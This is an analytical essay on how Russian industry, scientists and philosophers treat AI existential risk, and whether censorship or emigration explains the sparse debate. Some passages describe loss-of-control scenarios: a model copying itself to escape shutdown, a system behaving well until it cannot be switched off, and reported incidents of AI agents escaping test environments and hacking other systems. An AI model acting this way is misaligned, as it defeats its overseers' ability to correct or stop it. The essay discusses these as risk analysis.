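Clause 2.9 of the AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2021), a Russian industry document, is headed "Control of the recursive self-improvement" of AI systems. Recursive self-improvement is the central mechanism in the argument for existential risk. The alliance wrote the code with a government analytical centre and the economy ministry, and published it in October 2021, nearly a year and a half before the pause letter. TASS reported that Sber, Yandex, the social media company VK and the data-security company InfoWatch were among the first to sign.

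The clause is two sentences long. In the first, the drafters encourage signatories to work together on identifying and verifying ways of creating "strong" AI, and on preventing the threats it might carry. In the second, they call for the state to control the use of strong AI. Recursive self-improvement appears only in the heading. The drafters encourage companies to pursue the technology whose dangers they are supposed to prevent, and do not specify what companies should do if they find a way to create strong AI before they find a way to prevent those dangers.

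Several leading American developers have published safety frameworks for this purpose. Each framework names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, describes how the company will test for them, and commits it to certain steps if a model has them. The Russian code contains no such tests or thresholds, and no promise to stop. It does call for "comprehensive human supervision" and for people to be able to cancel an AI system's decisions, though only "where reasonably applicable". It also encourages independent risk assessment in critical cases, provided that the assessment protects trade secrets and does not harm the system's performance or information security.

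The code applies only to civilian systems, so it does not cover the military lead that Gref fears. Joining is voluntary, but the state may take membership into account when deciding which companies to support, which may help explain why so many organisations have joined. AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code*, the code's website, lists 1,294 signatories. Andrey Neznamov, a managing director at Sber, chairs the commission that implements the code, and its members include Alexander Krainov, who is responsible for developing AI technologies at Yandex.

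The commission has so far concentrated on nearer-term problems. By 2025 it had six working groups, on health care, education, justice, the humanitarian impact of AI, good practice and whether signatories were following the code. Its guidelines covered digital replicas of people, recommender systems and self-driving transport, according to Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025). More than 90 experts contributed to a 2024 White Paper on 42 ethical issues, and that paper may discuss strong AI in more depth.

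It is unclear whether Sber, Yandex or any other Russian developer has published its own framework covering loss of control. Sber has the most obvious reason to write one, since its chief executive expects the next generation of models to be declared AGI.

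## What Russian scientists and philosophers answer

Many of the Russian scientists who comment on AI would probably see no need for a framework on loss of control, because they don't expect people to lose control of AI. Some say that people can always switch a machine off, or that today's systems are too unreliable to threaten anyone. Others think careless and malicious people are the more urgent problem. Philosophers and social scientists tend to discuss AI as a change in civilisation, and few directly address the arguments of Bostrom, Russell or Yudkowsky.

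### Pulling the plug

Sergei Dudakov, the Tver dean who recommended pulling the plug, reasoned that AI hardware is an ordinary computer, "only very powerful", according to Vesti.ru. His argument has merit, because the largest models run in big data centres that have known addresses and use enormous amounts of electricity. People own these centres, supply their power and replace the chips that fail. Turchin had noted much the same weakness, writing that an AI system that killed everyone would soon lose its own supplies.

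The usual reply begins with the fact that a trained model is a set of files that can be copied, so unplugging one computer does nothing to a copy on another. Anna Belobragina (2025), a postgraduate at the National Research University of Electronic Technology in Moscow, explains Bostrom's version of this point in *"Digital Humanism" as a Way to Overcome the Existential Risks of Using Artificial Intelligence*. In his version, once an advanced AI exists, it can be copied many times, and people would struggle to track or control the copies. The threat has limits, since the largest models need many specialised chips and the owner of a suitable data centre might notice an intruder. But an agent that works over the internet can use computers belonging to many companies in several countries, and these can't all be disconnected from one place.

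Operators also have to know when to switch a system off. A capable system that expected them to do so if it misbehaved would have a reason to behave well until it became difficult to switch off.

Even operators who saw the danger might hesitate to act if the system was running payments, hospital records or a power grid. Alexander Kugaevskikh, an associate professor at ITMO University in St Petersburg, described part of this problem in a comment that Argumenty i Fakty published on 1 October 2026. He said people could lose skills they need if they hand too many management functions to AI.

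Dudakov is right that people can cut the power. But to rely on a shutdown, they would need to keep manual procedures and trained staff ready, and governments would need to agree in advance who switches off what. His own list of real risks also weakens his reassurance, because it includes mistakes in software design and errors in training, which he attributed to the guesswork in many AI methods. Learning the wrong aim is the training error that alignment researchers worry about most.

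### Systems that invent facts and set no goals

Kugaevskikh, who runs a master's programme in designing AI systems, now regularly comments on loss of control over AI in the Russian press. He told RT on 30 September that AI could take on more and more tasks but that people could not yet hand it full control of complex systems. The next day RuNews24 summarised his reasoning in a headline: AI systems "hallucinate and do not set goals", so it is too early to fear superintelligence. "Hallucinate" here means to state something false as fact.

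Unreliability is a serious obstacle to a machine takeover, because errors accumulate over a long plan. If a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will complete a 100-step plan only about 37 per cent of the time. A plan to seize power would probably need many more steps, with people trying to stop it. AI's lack of its own goals is another obstacle, because it leaves a system with no motive to seize power.

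By the same calculation, however, this protection could disappear quickly. If each step succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time, the system would complete the plan about 90 per cent of the time, and more often if it checked its work and corrected its errors. Dmitry Sheftelovich described an earlier change of this kind in a 2018 workbook by the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow foreign-policy organisation. At the start of 2016, he wrote, people thought a computer would need strong AI to play the board game Go well. After AlphaGo beat a champion that March, they reclassified Go as a problem for weak AI. Kugaevskikh seems to accept that abilities will keep growing, since RT's headline in September attributed to him the view that AI might surpass people in future.

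The point about goals is weaker. Like Gref's claim that people will always decide what to do, it leaves out the harm a system can do while pursuing a goal people gave it. Kugaevskikh himself had told RT on 19 September that AI works on the principle "I see the goal, I don't see obstacles". The two remarks are consistent if he meant that AI pursues goals but doesn't choose them, as he may have. But his point about goals would then be much less reassuring, because an operator trying to stop the system is one of the obstacles.

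Events in late 2026 also count against this reassurance. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed incidents in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Models of that generation still make things up, and the agents needed no ambitions of their own to cross a boundary their developers had set. The incidents show that an unreliable system can still be hard to contain, though they are not evidence that an agent can resist correction once people notice what it is doing.

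By then Kugaevskikh had gone further, telling RT on 1 December that leading developers' fears of losing control had little basis. Lenta.ru reported his reasoning the next day. He argued that people would not lose control of how neural networks behave just because the networks' logic and decisions became too complex to grasp. There is some sense in this, since a company's owners can dismiss a manager whose work they could not do themselves.

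In both cases, however, the person in charge can recognise a bad result in time, because the taxi arrives at the wrong address or the company loses money. In 2020, three Moscow mathematicians described a harder case, in which an AI recommends a decision that its users do not understand. The decision might save the situation, or it might lead to disaster because the system had met nothing similar in training. They compared this to being offered a magic wand. A manager who cannot judge the advice and refuses it too often will lose to competitors who accept it.

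### Careless and malicious users

According to HSE University, Aleksandr Khomyakov, the invited speaker at its seminar on badly trained AI, said that the danger of machines enslaving humanity had been greatly exaggerated and that AI remained just a program. He joked that people could equally fear their irons rising up to singe them. He thought the real threat came from whoever used the program.

Khomyakov gave practical examples. A doctor might trust a wrong reading of an X-ray, or a system that filters emergency calls might misunderstand a caller under stress. After some fatal accidents involving driverless cars, investigators found that the training had not included ambulances, overturned vans or parked fire engines. He was most alarmed that one talented programmer with unclear motives could control thousands of messages a second and use them to manipulate people. He also said that such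 programs were at most 95 per cent accurate. That isn't a general rule, but at 95 per cent accuracy, a hospital using such a system to read 200 scans a day would get about ten wrong.

The argument for putting these dangers first is that they already exist, people can count the victims, and engineers know roughly how to reduce them, none of which can be said of extinction. Still, the two concerns overlap more than Khomyakov's joke suggests. Both involve systems in situations their training didn't cover, whether a car encounters its first overturned van or a superintelligence has its first chance to take over the world. Work on the first problem may therefore help with the second, though carmakers can learn from an accident, while people might not survive a superintelligence's failure.

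Khomyakov did not rule out the larger danger either. He said that once an AI obtained a model of itself, it could refuse instructions and make its own decisions, and he called for preventive measures to stop AI going out of control. That remark contains most of the argument for existential risk, but the seminar's headline leaves it out. His threshold is hard to apply because chatbots can already describe what they are and what their makers forbid. Either they have a crude model of themselves or he meant something more demanding.

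Laurent Jacobs, the founder of iPavlov AI-Systems, thinks the main near-term threat is that AI will divide society by intellectual ability, according to Vesti.ru's article on Dudakov. Vitaly Sergeev, a corresponding member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, complained in January 2026 that people use "AI" for anything from deep automation to machine learning, and that this vagueness creates enormous expectations and serious risks. It may also explain why some of these answers don't address the question. An expert thinking of a diagnostic program can sensibly dismiss a machine uprising without having considered a system that does most intellectual work.

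### Scholars who see a change in civilisation

Akhromeeva, Malinetsky and Posashkov are the three mathematicians who wrote about the magic wand, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Cultural Problem* (2020). Georgy Malinetsky heads a department at the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics, where Smolin also works. The three mathematicians expected AI to disrupt the economy, warfare and everyday life too fast for most people to adapt. They thought the response had to come mainly from culture, by which they meant the limits people accept on their own actions.

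Malinetsky and his colleagues did fear the end of civilisation, but they expected it to come from nuclear weapons under automated control. Since the Cuban missile crisis, leaders have relied on a direct line to talk before either side acts. If both sides hand decisions to AI because it is faster, the machines could exchange billions of questions and answers before a leader picked up the telephone. Malinetsky and his colleagues quoted Lem's warning that unbelievably fast systems make mistakes unbelievably fast. They argued that once a computer error can decide the fate of the world, the end of civilisation is only a matter of time.

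Their example of a decision that machines should not take was the prisoner's dilemma, from game theory. Two suspects must each confess or deny a crime. In their version, each gets three years if both deny it and one year if both confess. If only one confesses, that one gets five years and the other goes free. They concluded that no calculation could tell a suspect what to do, but denying the crime gives a shorter sentence whatever the other suspect does. Two suspects who calculate correctly will therefore both deny it and serve three years instead of one. This makes their worry about nuclear strategy more serious, since a machine that reasoned perfectly for one side could still lead both sides to disaster.

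They were less reliable on other people's views. They reported that Harari and Tegmark concluded in a conversation in early 2020 that people should fear primitive AI in a hybrid war between nuclear powers rather than strong AI. Tegmark may have said this, but three years later the Future of Life Institute, which he heads, published the pause letter and warned in it about losing control of civilisation.

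Alexei Semenov, a full member of the Academy, took the foreign warnings more seriously. In his 2023 survey, he translated the extinction statement into Russian and wrote that such warnings came from leaders of the field, not from outside campaigners such as environmentalists or peace activists. He thought the alarm was on a larger scale than the warnings from the creators of nuclear weapons, who had known they were building a weapon.

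Semenov's remedies, however, address the flood of convincing falsehoods that he, following Harari, considered an urgent danger. He proposed an "Ark" of knowledge, based on an existing project at Moscow State University, in which scholars would vouch for publications, experimental data and textbooks, and a blockchain would protect the record. An encyclopedia written and reviewed by people would give the public access to it, and schools would teach children to question what they read. These are sensible defences against falsehoods, but an archive would not stop a system that its makers could no longer correct. Semenov explained the warning about extinction clearly but left most of the response to governments and companies.

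The most direct rejection of the danger comes from a family of scholars writing in English. In *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence*, Grinin, Grinin and Grinin (2024) called the fear that AI will subjugate people "technological hysteria". They argued that somebody controls every technology, and that the danger comes from states, intelligence services, corporations and "globalists" who answer to no one. In their view, the alarm of 2023 arose largely because AI companies wanted to raise the price of technology shares, and talk of enslavement by machines distracts people from the machines' owners.

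This has a practical advantage, because a court can question an owner and a parliament can tax or break up a company. The commercial motive is also real, though it doesn't explain why people with no shares to sell have issued the same warnings. The argument depends on AI always remaining a tool, and Grinin and colleagues offered little more than conviction that it will. They wrote that no non-human intelligence is an independent actor "and, we believe, ever will be". They were responding to the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had described how frightened he was, and not to anyone who had set out the reasons for that fear step by step.

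They also knew of research suggesting that aligning language models has fundamental limits. They accepted that accidents would happen, but expected safety rules to make them rare and tolerable, as with other machines. That argument works only for accidents people can survive. Their policy advice was more cautious than their theory. They wanted tight limits on AI early, because restrictions are easier to loosen later than to impose. Many supporters of a pause would agree. Their distrust of "globalists" resembles the Kremlin's suspicion of foreign models, but they also worried that regulating AI might strengthen governments.

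A. A. Sapunkov (2024) of Omsk State University expressed a similar fear in *Критика искусственного интеллекта и когнитивной науки* ("A critique of artificial intelligence and cognitive science"), published in a Kazakh journal. He examined how ruling elites might use AI to keep power, whatever the consequences.

### Papers that discuss Bostrom and Russell

Belobragina is unusual among these authors because she starts from the arguments for existential risk. She takes four threats from Bostrom: copying, a sudden jump to superintelligence, a system that begins to set its own aims, and thinking that people cannot predict. She regards AI's change from a tool to an autonomous agent, which the Grinins rule out, as the key moment.

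She adopts Russell's criticism that AI developers build machines to achieve fixed objectives, although people can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly. He proposed instead that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, begin uncertain about what they are, and learn about them mainly from how people behave.

Uncertainty is important because it gives the machine a reason to let its owner switch it off, which bears on Dudakov's plug, although Belobragina does not make the connection. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to its owner. If it goes ahead without consulting the owner, the expected value is zero, the same as if it switched itself off. If it leaves the switch with an owner who can tell a good plan from a bad one, the expected value rises to 5, because the owner will stop the bad plan and allow the good one.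 A machine that was certain of its plan would gain nothing by leaving the switch alone. The reasoning fails if the owner judges badly or if the machine's goals never included satisfying human preferences, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that they do.

Belobragina's paper is a good introduction to existential risk but does little to solve it. Her answer is "digital humanism", a mainly European school of thought. Its supporters want public discussion of the rules for algorithms, hold developers responsible for the results, and oppose fully automated decisions where human rights are at stake. She admits that digital humanism supplies no clear set of tools and says that nobody can prevent the singularity. She still thinks philosophers of technology should preserve the belief that people can keep AI under control. If the singularity means what Bostrom feared, it's hard to see what would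 justify that belief.

She cites two earlier Russian-language articles on the subject. One, by Yu. I. Sokolov, is from 2019 and discusses the existential risk of the singularity. In the other, from 2023, Yulia Nazarova and A. Yu. Kashirin argue from Bostrom's work that two transhumanist values, technical progress and global safety, can conflict and so create existential risks. She also cites a more optimistic view from Jeff Hawkins, an American neuroscientist who thinks no machine can surpass people in every field. The Russian edition of his book that she used is part of Sber's library of recommended reading.

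Diana Gasparyan, a philosopher who also took part in the Khomyakov seminar, reviews the foreign literature on alignment in *Этические дилеммы развития искусственного интеллекта в цифровую эпоху* ("Ethical dilemmas of AI development in the digital age"). She cites a 2012–2013 survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller in which experts put the chance that superintelligence would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity at about one in three. She also explains the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that alignment is partly a political problem. Because people disagree about morality, Gabriel wants developers to look for principles that people with different beliefs can accept, and to avoid tying AI too closely to the morals of one period. Any government that wants a model to carry its own national values would find that standard difficult to meet.

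The table compares the main works by where they appeared, which danger they present as the greatest, and how they use the three best-known authors on existential risk.

| Work | Where it appeared | Main danger | Bostrom, Russell or Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian International Affairs Council, 2018 | The council's own series | An arms race in AI | The first chapter cites Yudkowsky on general intelligence, not on extinction |
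| Akhromeeva and colleagues, 2020 | *Observatory of Culture* | Nuclear war by computer error | None cited |
| Semenov, 2023 | *Doklady*, a journal of the Academy of Sciences | False knowledge and manipulation | Relies mainly on open letters and Harari |
| Grinin and colleagues, 2024 | *Social Evolution & History*, in English | Unaccountable elites | None cited |
| Belobragina, 2025 | *Pushkin Leningrad State University Journal* | Superintelligence beyond control | Bostrom and Russell, at length |
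| Gasparyan, undated | HSE University website | Loss of trust, skills and shared values | Bostrom and Russell |

These few works are not a full bibliography, but among them the authors closest to the argument for extinction are philosophers, and the mathematicians mostly discuss other dangers. None of the six responds to Yudkowsky's warnings, even though volunteers had translated many of his essays.

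Technical work is harder to find. Russian companies that offer chatbots have to train them to follow instructions and refuse some requests, which engineers often call alignment. Finding methods that would still work on a system more capable than its makers is a different problem, and no machine-learning group based in Russia is known to have published results aimed at it, though a specialist could easily have done relevant work on interpreting or testing models under another name. Sergei Kuznetsov of HSE, who called the threats real when Zvezda asked him about Soares, is the clearest example of a Russia-based computer scientist who accepts the danger, but his comments were about policing an agreement.

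### Losing what is human

In *How and why to overcome the barriers between us and AGI*, Smolin and Shen suggest why so few of their colleagues work on the problem. They say that AGI has been a practical goal since about 2017, but that most scientists still believe machines can never replace people, who have souls, feelings and empathy. This is their impression, not a survey result. Researchers who believe this have little reason to prepare for a machine that surpasses people, though they may have strong reasons to resent one that imitates people.

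Religious and nationalist critics express that resentment more openly. Patriarch Kirill's remark about the apocalypse is the best-known example from the Church. The essayist Tatyana Shabaeva (2026) made a fuller argument in *Предательство* ("Betrayal"), published on 5 October 2026 on the site of the Agency of Political News, which has long published Russian nationalist writers. She was answering a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman described a coming merger of people and machines. Altman thought that people would either merge with AI or serve as its "biological bootloader", meaning the simple program that starts a more important one and is then no longer needed.

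Altman also wrote that two species that want the same thing will come into conflict if only one of them can have it. Shabaeva quotes the passage, but she says she knows that the attempt to create humanity's successors will fail. She still accuses people of betrayal, because they have allowed the attempt to begin and are already making the world worse and more dangerous for their children. Her first detailed complaint is about creative work. She argues that copyright owners used to fight for payment for every photograph, yet neural networks were able to take in all of human knowledge and art, and exist only because they did so.

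She is also one of the few Russian authors here who object to AI sovereignty itself. She writes that rulers equate developing AI with preserving state sovereignty, and are bringing AI into government, courts, schools and armies. A Russian model trained on Russian books would not satisfy her, because it would replace Russian authors just as an American one would.

Malinetsky and his colleagues had some of the same worries. They opened one part of their paper with Martin Heidegger's claim that the real threat is to the essence of the human being, and complained that computers had ruined chess by making grandmasters look slow. They also said that culture and conscience regulate their own civilisation, while law regulates the West.

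The fear that people will lose their humanity is hard to test, because those who hold it rarely say what would show that the loss had happened. Some of it may be dislike of new technology. But it raises a question that alignment research cannot answer. If developers learned to build a superintelligence that obeyed people perfectly, most of the argument about accidental extinction would no longer apply, but Shabaeva would still object to people handing over their thinking and their art.

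The two sides could still agree on stopping the most ambitious projects. In the United States, religious leaders and nationalists such as Steve Bannon joined computer scientists in signing the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. No comparable alliance is known in Russia, where the critics who fear for the soul seem to write for different readers than the few who fear extinction.

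## Whether censorship explains the silence

To build an alliance like the American one, people in Russia would have to hold meetings, publish appeals and probably take some money from abroad, and Russian law makes all of this risky. Censorship, though banned by Article 29 of the Russian constitution, is therefore an obvious explanation for how little they argue about human extinction. It could work directly, if the authorities punish people for saying that AI could kill everyone, or remove what they write. It could also work indirectly, if officials have no particular interest in the subject but the laws they use to control politics and foreign ties weaken the groups, funding and habits of argument that such a debate needs.

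If the state directly censors the claim that AI could destroy humanity, there should be fines, blocked pages or deleted articles over that claim, and state outlets should avoid it themselves. If censorship works indirectly, there should be no such cases, and people should still read about the subject privately while organisations fail, especially those with foreign ties.

### The foreign agent label

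The foreign agent law first applied, in 2012, to organisations that received foreign money and took part in loosely defined "political activity". Parliament extended it to media outlets and individuals between 2017 and 2020 and combined the rules in a single law in 2022, according to ICNL, an American organisation that tracks civil society law. The Justice Ministry adds names to the register without a trial. Help from abroad no longer has to be financial, as The Moscow Times' *Putin Signs Law Making It Easier to Prosecute ‘Foreign Agents’* (2025) explains, and publishing for the general public can count as the qualifying activity. Human Rights Without Frontiers, a Brussels organisation, warns that scientists and bloggers can fall under the law for purely professional work.

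Foreign agents must report on their activities and finances, mark everything they publish, and tell employers and business partners about their status. In 2025 the authorities also barred them from any education-related activity and from accessing income from intellectual property, such as book royalties, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026*. *Foreign agents*, a guide from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), puts the fine for an individual who leaves out the mark at up to 50,000 roubles, or about €510. Since January 2026, one fine has been enough to make the next violation a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, The Insider reported.

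Moving abroad gives only partial protection. Since June 2025, Russian courts have been able to punish foreign agents in their absence for offences committed in other countries. In July 2026 the State Duma passed further restrictions on people who stay abroad to evade punishment. They will lose access to banking apps and the government services website, and the state will freeze their property, according to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva.

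The label could affect the debate on AI. Suppose a Moscow translator accepts a travel grant from a Californian institute and posts essays on superintelligence in Russian. As the law is written, that might be enough for the ministry to label her. She would then have to put the mark on every essay and could not teach a course about them. Under a law published on 2 December 2026, libraries could not buy her books or let her give a talk, and could lend the copies they already had only to adults, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta. The books would also need an "18+" mark and a disclaimer, Kommersant reported.

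A reading group that invited her would also face some risk. Since 2023 the ministry has been able to warn anyone whose actions help a foreign agent break the rules. An organisation that ignores the warning can be fined 200,000 to 300,000 roubles, which might deter the owner of a small café from hosting her.

Russia tightened its rules on foreign agents' finances and publicity in 2026. ICNL's *Amendments to Russia’s Foreign Agents Legislation* describes a June law that gave the Justice Ministry more access to financial information and made inspections easier. The same law barred foreign agents from commissioning public-interest advertising, according to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma tightens rules for ‘foreign agents’* (2026). A campaign against superintelligence that was labelled a foreign agent therefore could not buy such advertising. In November the ministry published a draft order that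 would make banks report who sends money to foreign agents, Meduza's *Russia’s Justice Ministry seeks bank records on ‘foreign agents’* (2026) reported. Banks could then have to report even someone who gave 500 roubles to a translator labelled a foreign agent.

### Undesirable organisations and foreign branches

The undesirable organisation label applies to foreign and international bodies, but Russians bear much of the risk. A listed organisation may not run projects or distribute anything in Russia. According to EUAA's *Legislation on undesirable organisations and foreign agents*, people can also break the law by donating to it, attending its public events, or sharing links to it or quotations from its work. A first offence usually brings a fine, and a repeat offence can bring up to four years in prison. ICNL adds that Russians may not accept assets from a listed organisation.

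These rules can affect a text about AI whatever its content. Meduza and The Moscow Times are on the list, so if either published an essay on alignment, someone in Russia could be fined for posting the link, even if the essay had nothing to do with politics. The same could soon apply to Wikipedia, a much larger source. The magazine Profile reported that in November 2026 prosecutors warned the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, that it might be declared undesirable.

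A grant from abroad would become dangerous if the funder were listed. Even if the funder is not listed, its grants to Russians are tax-exempt only if it is on a separate, government-approved list, and ICNL says access to that list is severely limited. A researcher could still take a taxable grant from a funder on neither list, but the grant might later help the ministry to label the researcher a foreign agent.

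The nearest precedent in science is the Dynasty Foundation, which the Russian businessman Dmitry Zimin funded to support research fellowships, public lectures and translations of popular-science books. It closed in 2015 after the authorities labelled it a foreign agent. They declared its successor undesirable ten years later, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Declares Zimin Foundation ‘Undesirable’* (2025). A donor like Dynasty could have paid for a book or a lecture series on AI risk, though it is unknown whether Dynasty would have wanted to. Its case shows that the authorities were willing to act against a foundation whose work was mainly scientific and educational.

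Teaching from abroad is not safe either. Radio Svoboda reported that in 2026 the Russian authorities declared undesirable a "Faculty of Liberal Arts and Sciences" that émigré Russian scholars had founded in Montenegro. A Russian-language course on AI risk, taught online from Belgrade, could also be declared undesirable if officials disliked its teachers.

A less familiar law from August 2023 would matter more to campaigners. It bans participation in the Russian branch of a foreign non-profit organisation unless the Justice Ministry has registered the branch. Participants face fines of 3,000 to 5,000 roubles and, after two such cases in a year, up to two years in prison. Organisers face up to three years in prison, even for a first offence. Opening a Moscow chapter of PauseAI, a campaign that began in the Netherlands in 2023, would therefore be a serious risk. The law may explain why there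 is no known chapter now, but it cannot explain why Russians had not started a similar group before 2023.

### War, lectures and websites

Under the wartime speech laws in force since the invasion, anyone who contradicts the official account of the war can be fined for "discrediting" the armed forces or prosecuted for spreading "fakes", which carries up to 15 years in prison in the gravest cases. An essay about superintelligence would not come close to breaking these laws, but one about autonomous weapons easily could, because an author using evidence from Ukraine would have to say what the Russian army had done there.

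Turchin's last known newsletter discussed the war and came out in March 2022. The "fakes" law took effect on 4 March. The law may be why no later issues are known, but the timing could just as well be a coincidence.

Lectures and seminars come under a 2021 amendment to the education law. ICNL considered the amendment's definition of "educational outreach activities" broad enough to cover almost any seminar, round table or training session, and feared that the state would use it against non-profit organisations. The detailed rules followed in July 2022, but a 2023 order requires advance notice only from non-profit organisations that use public money for outreach to minors. A dozen adults meeting at home to read Bostrom would probably not be covered, and there is no known penalty for such a group.

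Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, has blocked Discord, where PauseAI and many online AI communities organise, though Russians can still reach it through a VPN, a service that hides which sites a user visits. On 10 February 2026 it also began slowing down Telegram, according to The Russian Reader's *Little Stalin*. Vesti.ru was still inviting readers to its Telegram channel in October, so the messenger still had some use. But small groups lose some members with each obstacle, since mildly curious newcomers may not bother with a VPN.

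Since November 2024, the owner of any page or channel with more than 10,000 followers has also had to register with Roskomnadzor. If a page or channel is unregistered, others may not repost its content, and its owner may not tell readers how to support it financially. Kocherga's VK page once had more than 10,000 followers, so under these rules its organisers would have had to identify themselves to the state before asking for donations.

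### The missing cases

The Russian authorities are not known to have labelled, fined or prosecuted anyone for arguing that AI could cause extinction, or to have closed an event or banned a book for that reason. This is a null result, and the evidence for parts of it is weak.

The weakest parts concern websites and funders. There is no known report of a block on LessWrong, and it is unclear whether the EA Forum opens in Russia without a VPN. Checking the official registry of blocked sites would not settle this, because the registry seems incomplete. *How Internet censorship changed in Russia during the 1st year*, a study by OONI, which measures blocking from inside networks, found 494 blocked domains between January 2022 and February 2023. Of these, 48 (nearly one in ten) did not appear to be in the registry. A reliable answer would require repeated tests from several Russian internet providers.

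No major funder of work on AI risk, such as Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) or the Future of Life Institute, is known to be on Russia's list of undesirable organisations. But the list has hundreds of entries and grows quickly. The Justice Ministry added 11 organisations in one day in October 2026, from eight countries including the United States, according to Life.ru's *Минюст внёс 11 иностранных организаций в перечень нежелательных в РФ* (2026). Ruling out a match would require checking every funder's legal name against the whole list.

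The reasons officials give for their decisions are more informative. In November 2026 the ministry labelled two opposition parties, a poet, a feminist activist and several others foreign agents. It accused them of spreading false information about government policy and opposing the invasion, according to Meduza's *Russia adds two unregistered antiwar opposition parties to its ‘foreign agents’ list* (2026). Meduza's *Moscow adds Natalia Arno, head of the U.S.-based Free Russia Foundation* (2026) reported that the ministry gave much the same reasons on 4 December for adding her and an LGBT initiative. Officials can also act against a technical website, but in the best-documented case their reason was unrelated to AI. According to OONI, Roskomnadzor blocked part of a censorship database in 2024 and told the site's owners it had done so because that part contained information about getting around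 blocks.

Among writers on AI risk, Mikhail Samin comes closest to being persecuted, but the danger to him comes from his political work with Vesna and Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation, both of which Russian courts have banned as extremist. People charged under the extremism laws go on an official register, often before trial (The Moscow Times, 2025). Samin had also worried about the law on LGBTQ content, but his Harry Potter books still reached libraries.

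The EA Forum post *Let Russians go abroad* mentions a Russian machine-learning researcher whose AI safety grant was cancelled because of foreign sanctions, not Russian censorship. This is the only reported loss of such a grant.

We can infer little from the absence of cases alone, because there are so few people to punish. If 20 Russians argued publicly about extinction and each had a 5 per cent chance of getting into trouble for it, the chance that none of them would is about 36 per cent (0.95 to the power of 20). There might therefore be no cases even if the authorities were fairly hostile.

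### State media and the direct form

State outlets' coverage is much stronger evidence. InoSMI told its readers that the risk of death from AI was above 50 per cent, and RT and RIA Novosti have carried similar warnings. Editors would be unlikely to put the subject in their headlines if they feared punishment for covering it.

A defender of the direct form could reply that the state tolerates these stories because they are about American companies, and would react differently to a Russian who said the same of Sber. The objection is reasonable, but three Russians have come close to testing it, and none is known to have suffered for it. Sergei Kuznetsov called the threats real on the Defence Ministry's own channel. Mikhail Piradov predicted humanity's death at a press conference while he was vice-president of the Academy of Sciences. Tatyana Shabaeva attacked the state's pursuit of sovereign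 AI outright. Shabaeva writes for a nationalist audience, though, and the state might be less tolerant of a liberal critic with foreign friends.

The state does censor religion, a subject that is not always political. Forum 18 reports in *Internet censorship and freedom of religion or belief* that officials may block websites specifically for their religious content, and that this discourages people from publishing views the authorities dislike. So when officials object to a subject, outside monitors can usually document it. There is no comparable record for AI risk, so the state probably does not censor discussion of it directly.

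### What would confirm the indirect form

The idea that censorship limited the debate indirectly fits the general pattern. Volunteers kept translating texts about AI risk after 2022, while Kocherga, the main place to discuss them in person, closed. But other explanations fit this pattern too, and Kocherga's troubles began well before the harshest laws.

The law has not stopped Russians from forming organisations either. The Justice Ministry counted 217,291 registered non-commercial organisations in August 2024. Many depend on the state or avoid controversy, but the figure suggests that a modest domestic club on the future of AI would be legal. China also has strict censorship, and it has not silenced debate there about whether AI could destroy humanity.

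One small piece of first-hand evidence supports the indirect form. In 2018, when a reader suggested that Kocherga apply for a grant, Matyukhin wondered whether its status as a business would cause legal problems. He added that he had heard non-profits in Russia could be politically complicated, though he still thought an application was worth trying. His remark shows that an organiser of the relevant kind was considering the political risk of a legal structure four years before the invasion.

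The case would be much stronger if several more organisers said they had refused a foreign grant or cancelled a meeting because of these laws. It would also help to compare Moscow's clubs for philosophy, chess, programming and popular science, some of which have foreign partners. If those with foreign partners closed after 2022 at a much higher rate than otherwise similar clubs, the laws would be a likely cause, although sanctions could explain some of the difference. Emigration or lack of money would be a better explanation if both kinds closed at the same rate.

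A group that stopped meeting within weeks of a new law is better evidence of censorship than one that faded over several years. Nobody has collected closing dates for groups interested in AI risk, and there may be too few closures to show a pattern.

Censorship's effect on habits of argument would be the hardest to measure. Someone who has seen neighbours fined for posting a link may stop signing open letters, even harmless ones. That could help explain why so few Russians signed the extinction statement, but no one is known to have said so.

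### Criticising the president's favourite technology

People may also keep quiet to protect their careers, even when speaking out would be legal. A researcher whose laboratory depends on state money or on Sber's goodwill might reasonably decide not to say that the Russian models Putin promotes could cause a catastrophe. This is an inference, as no Russian scientist, official or former employee is known to have said they held back for this reason.

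Censorship could plausibly explain the silence, because a scientist who warned the public might annoy the people who approve grants and would change little, since Russia is not close to building a superintelligence. But Putin's own warnings weaken this explanation, because they make it safe for scientists to discuss dangers such as cyberattacks. The pressure, if it exists, would apply mainly to the argument that Russia should stop or slow its own development. Very few Russian scientists make that argument, but censorship may not be the reason, since many Russian scientists give technical reasons for not fearing superintelligence and may believe what they say.

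An anonymous survey could distinguish between the two possibilities by asking researchers to estimate the risk and then asking whether they would repeat that estimate in an interview under their own names. If many said they would not, that would be good evidence of self-censorship, particularly if the share were higher at state laboratories than among Russian researchers abroad.

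## Whether emigration removed the people who would have argued

Many respondents to such a survey would be living abroad. Russian researchers began leaving in large numbers in the 1990s, and another wave left after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Perhaps people in Russia argue so little about extinction because those who would have argued about it have emigrated. If so, the debate should have been livelier before they left, and they should have continued it abroad, in Russian or English.

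### The long outflow since the 1990s

In *Brain Drain and Brain Gain in Russia*, Subbotin and Aref (2020) used more than 2.4 million Scopus publications to track everyone who published from a Russian address between 1996 and 2020. They counted a researcher as having moved when the country that appeared most often in their affiliations changed. The net loss peaked in 2000 at almost nine researchers per 1,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Russian brain drain eases but emigrants still most highly cited*. After 2010 it was much closer to zero, and at times more researchers arrived than left. But the earlier losses had added up, and mathematics and computer science were among the disciplines that lost most.

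Kocherga opened in 2015 and Turchin started his newsletter in 2019, both in years when about as many people were arriving as leaving. The debate was small even then, which suggests that emigration was not the main reason it was small.

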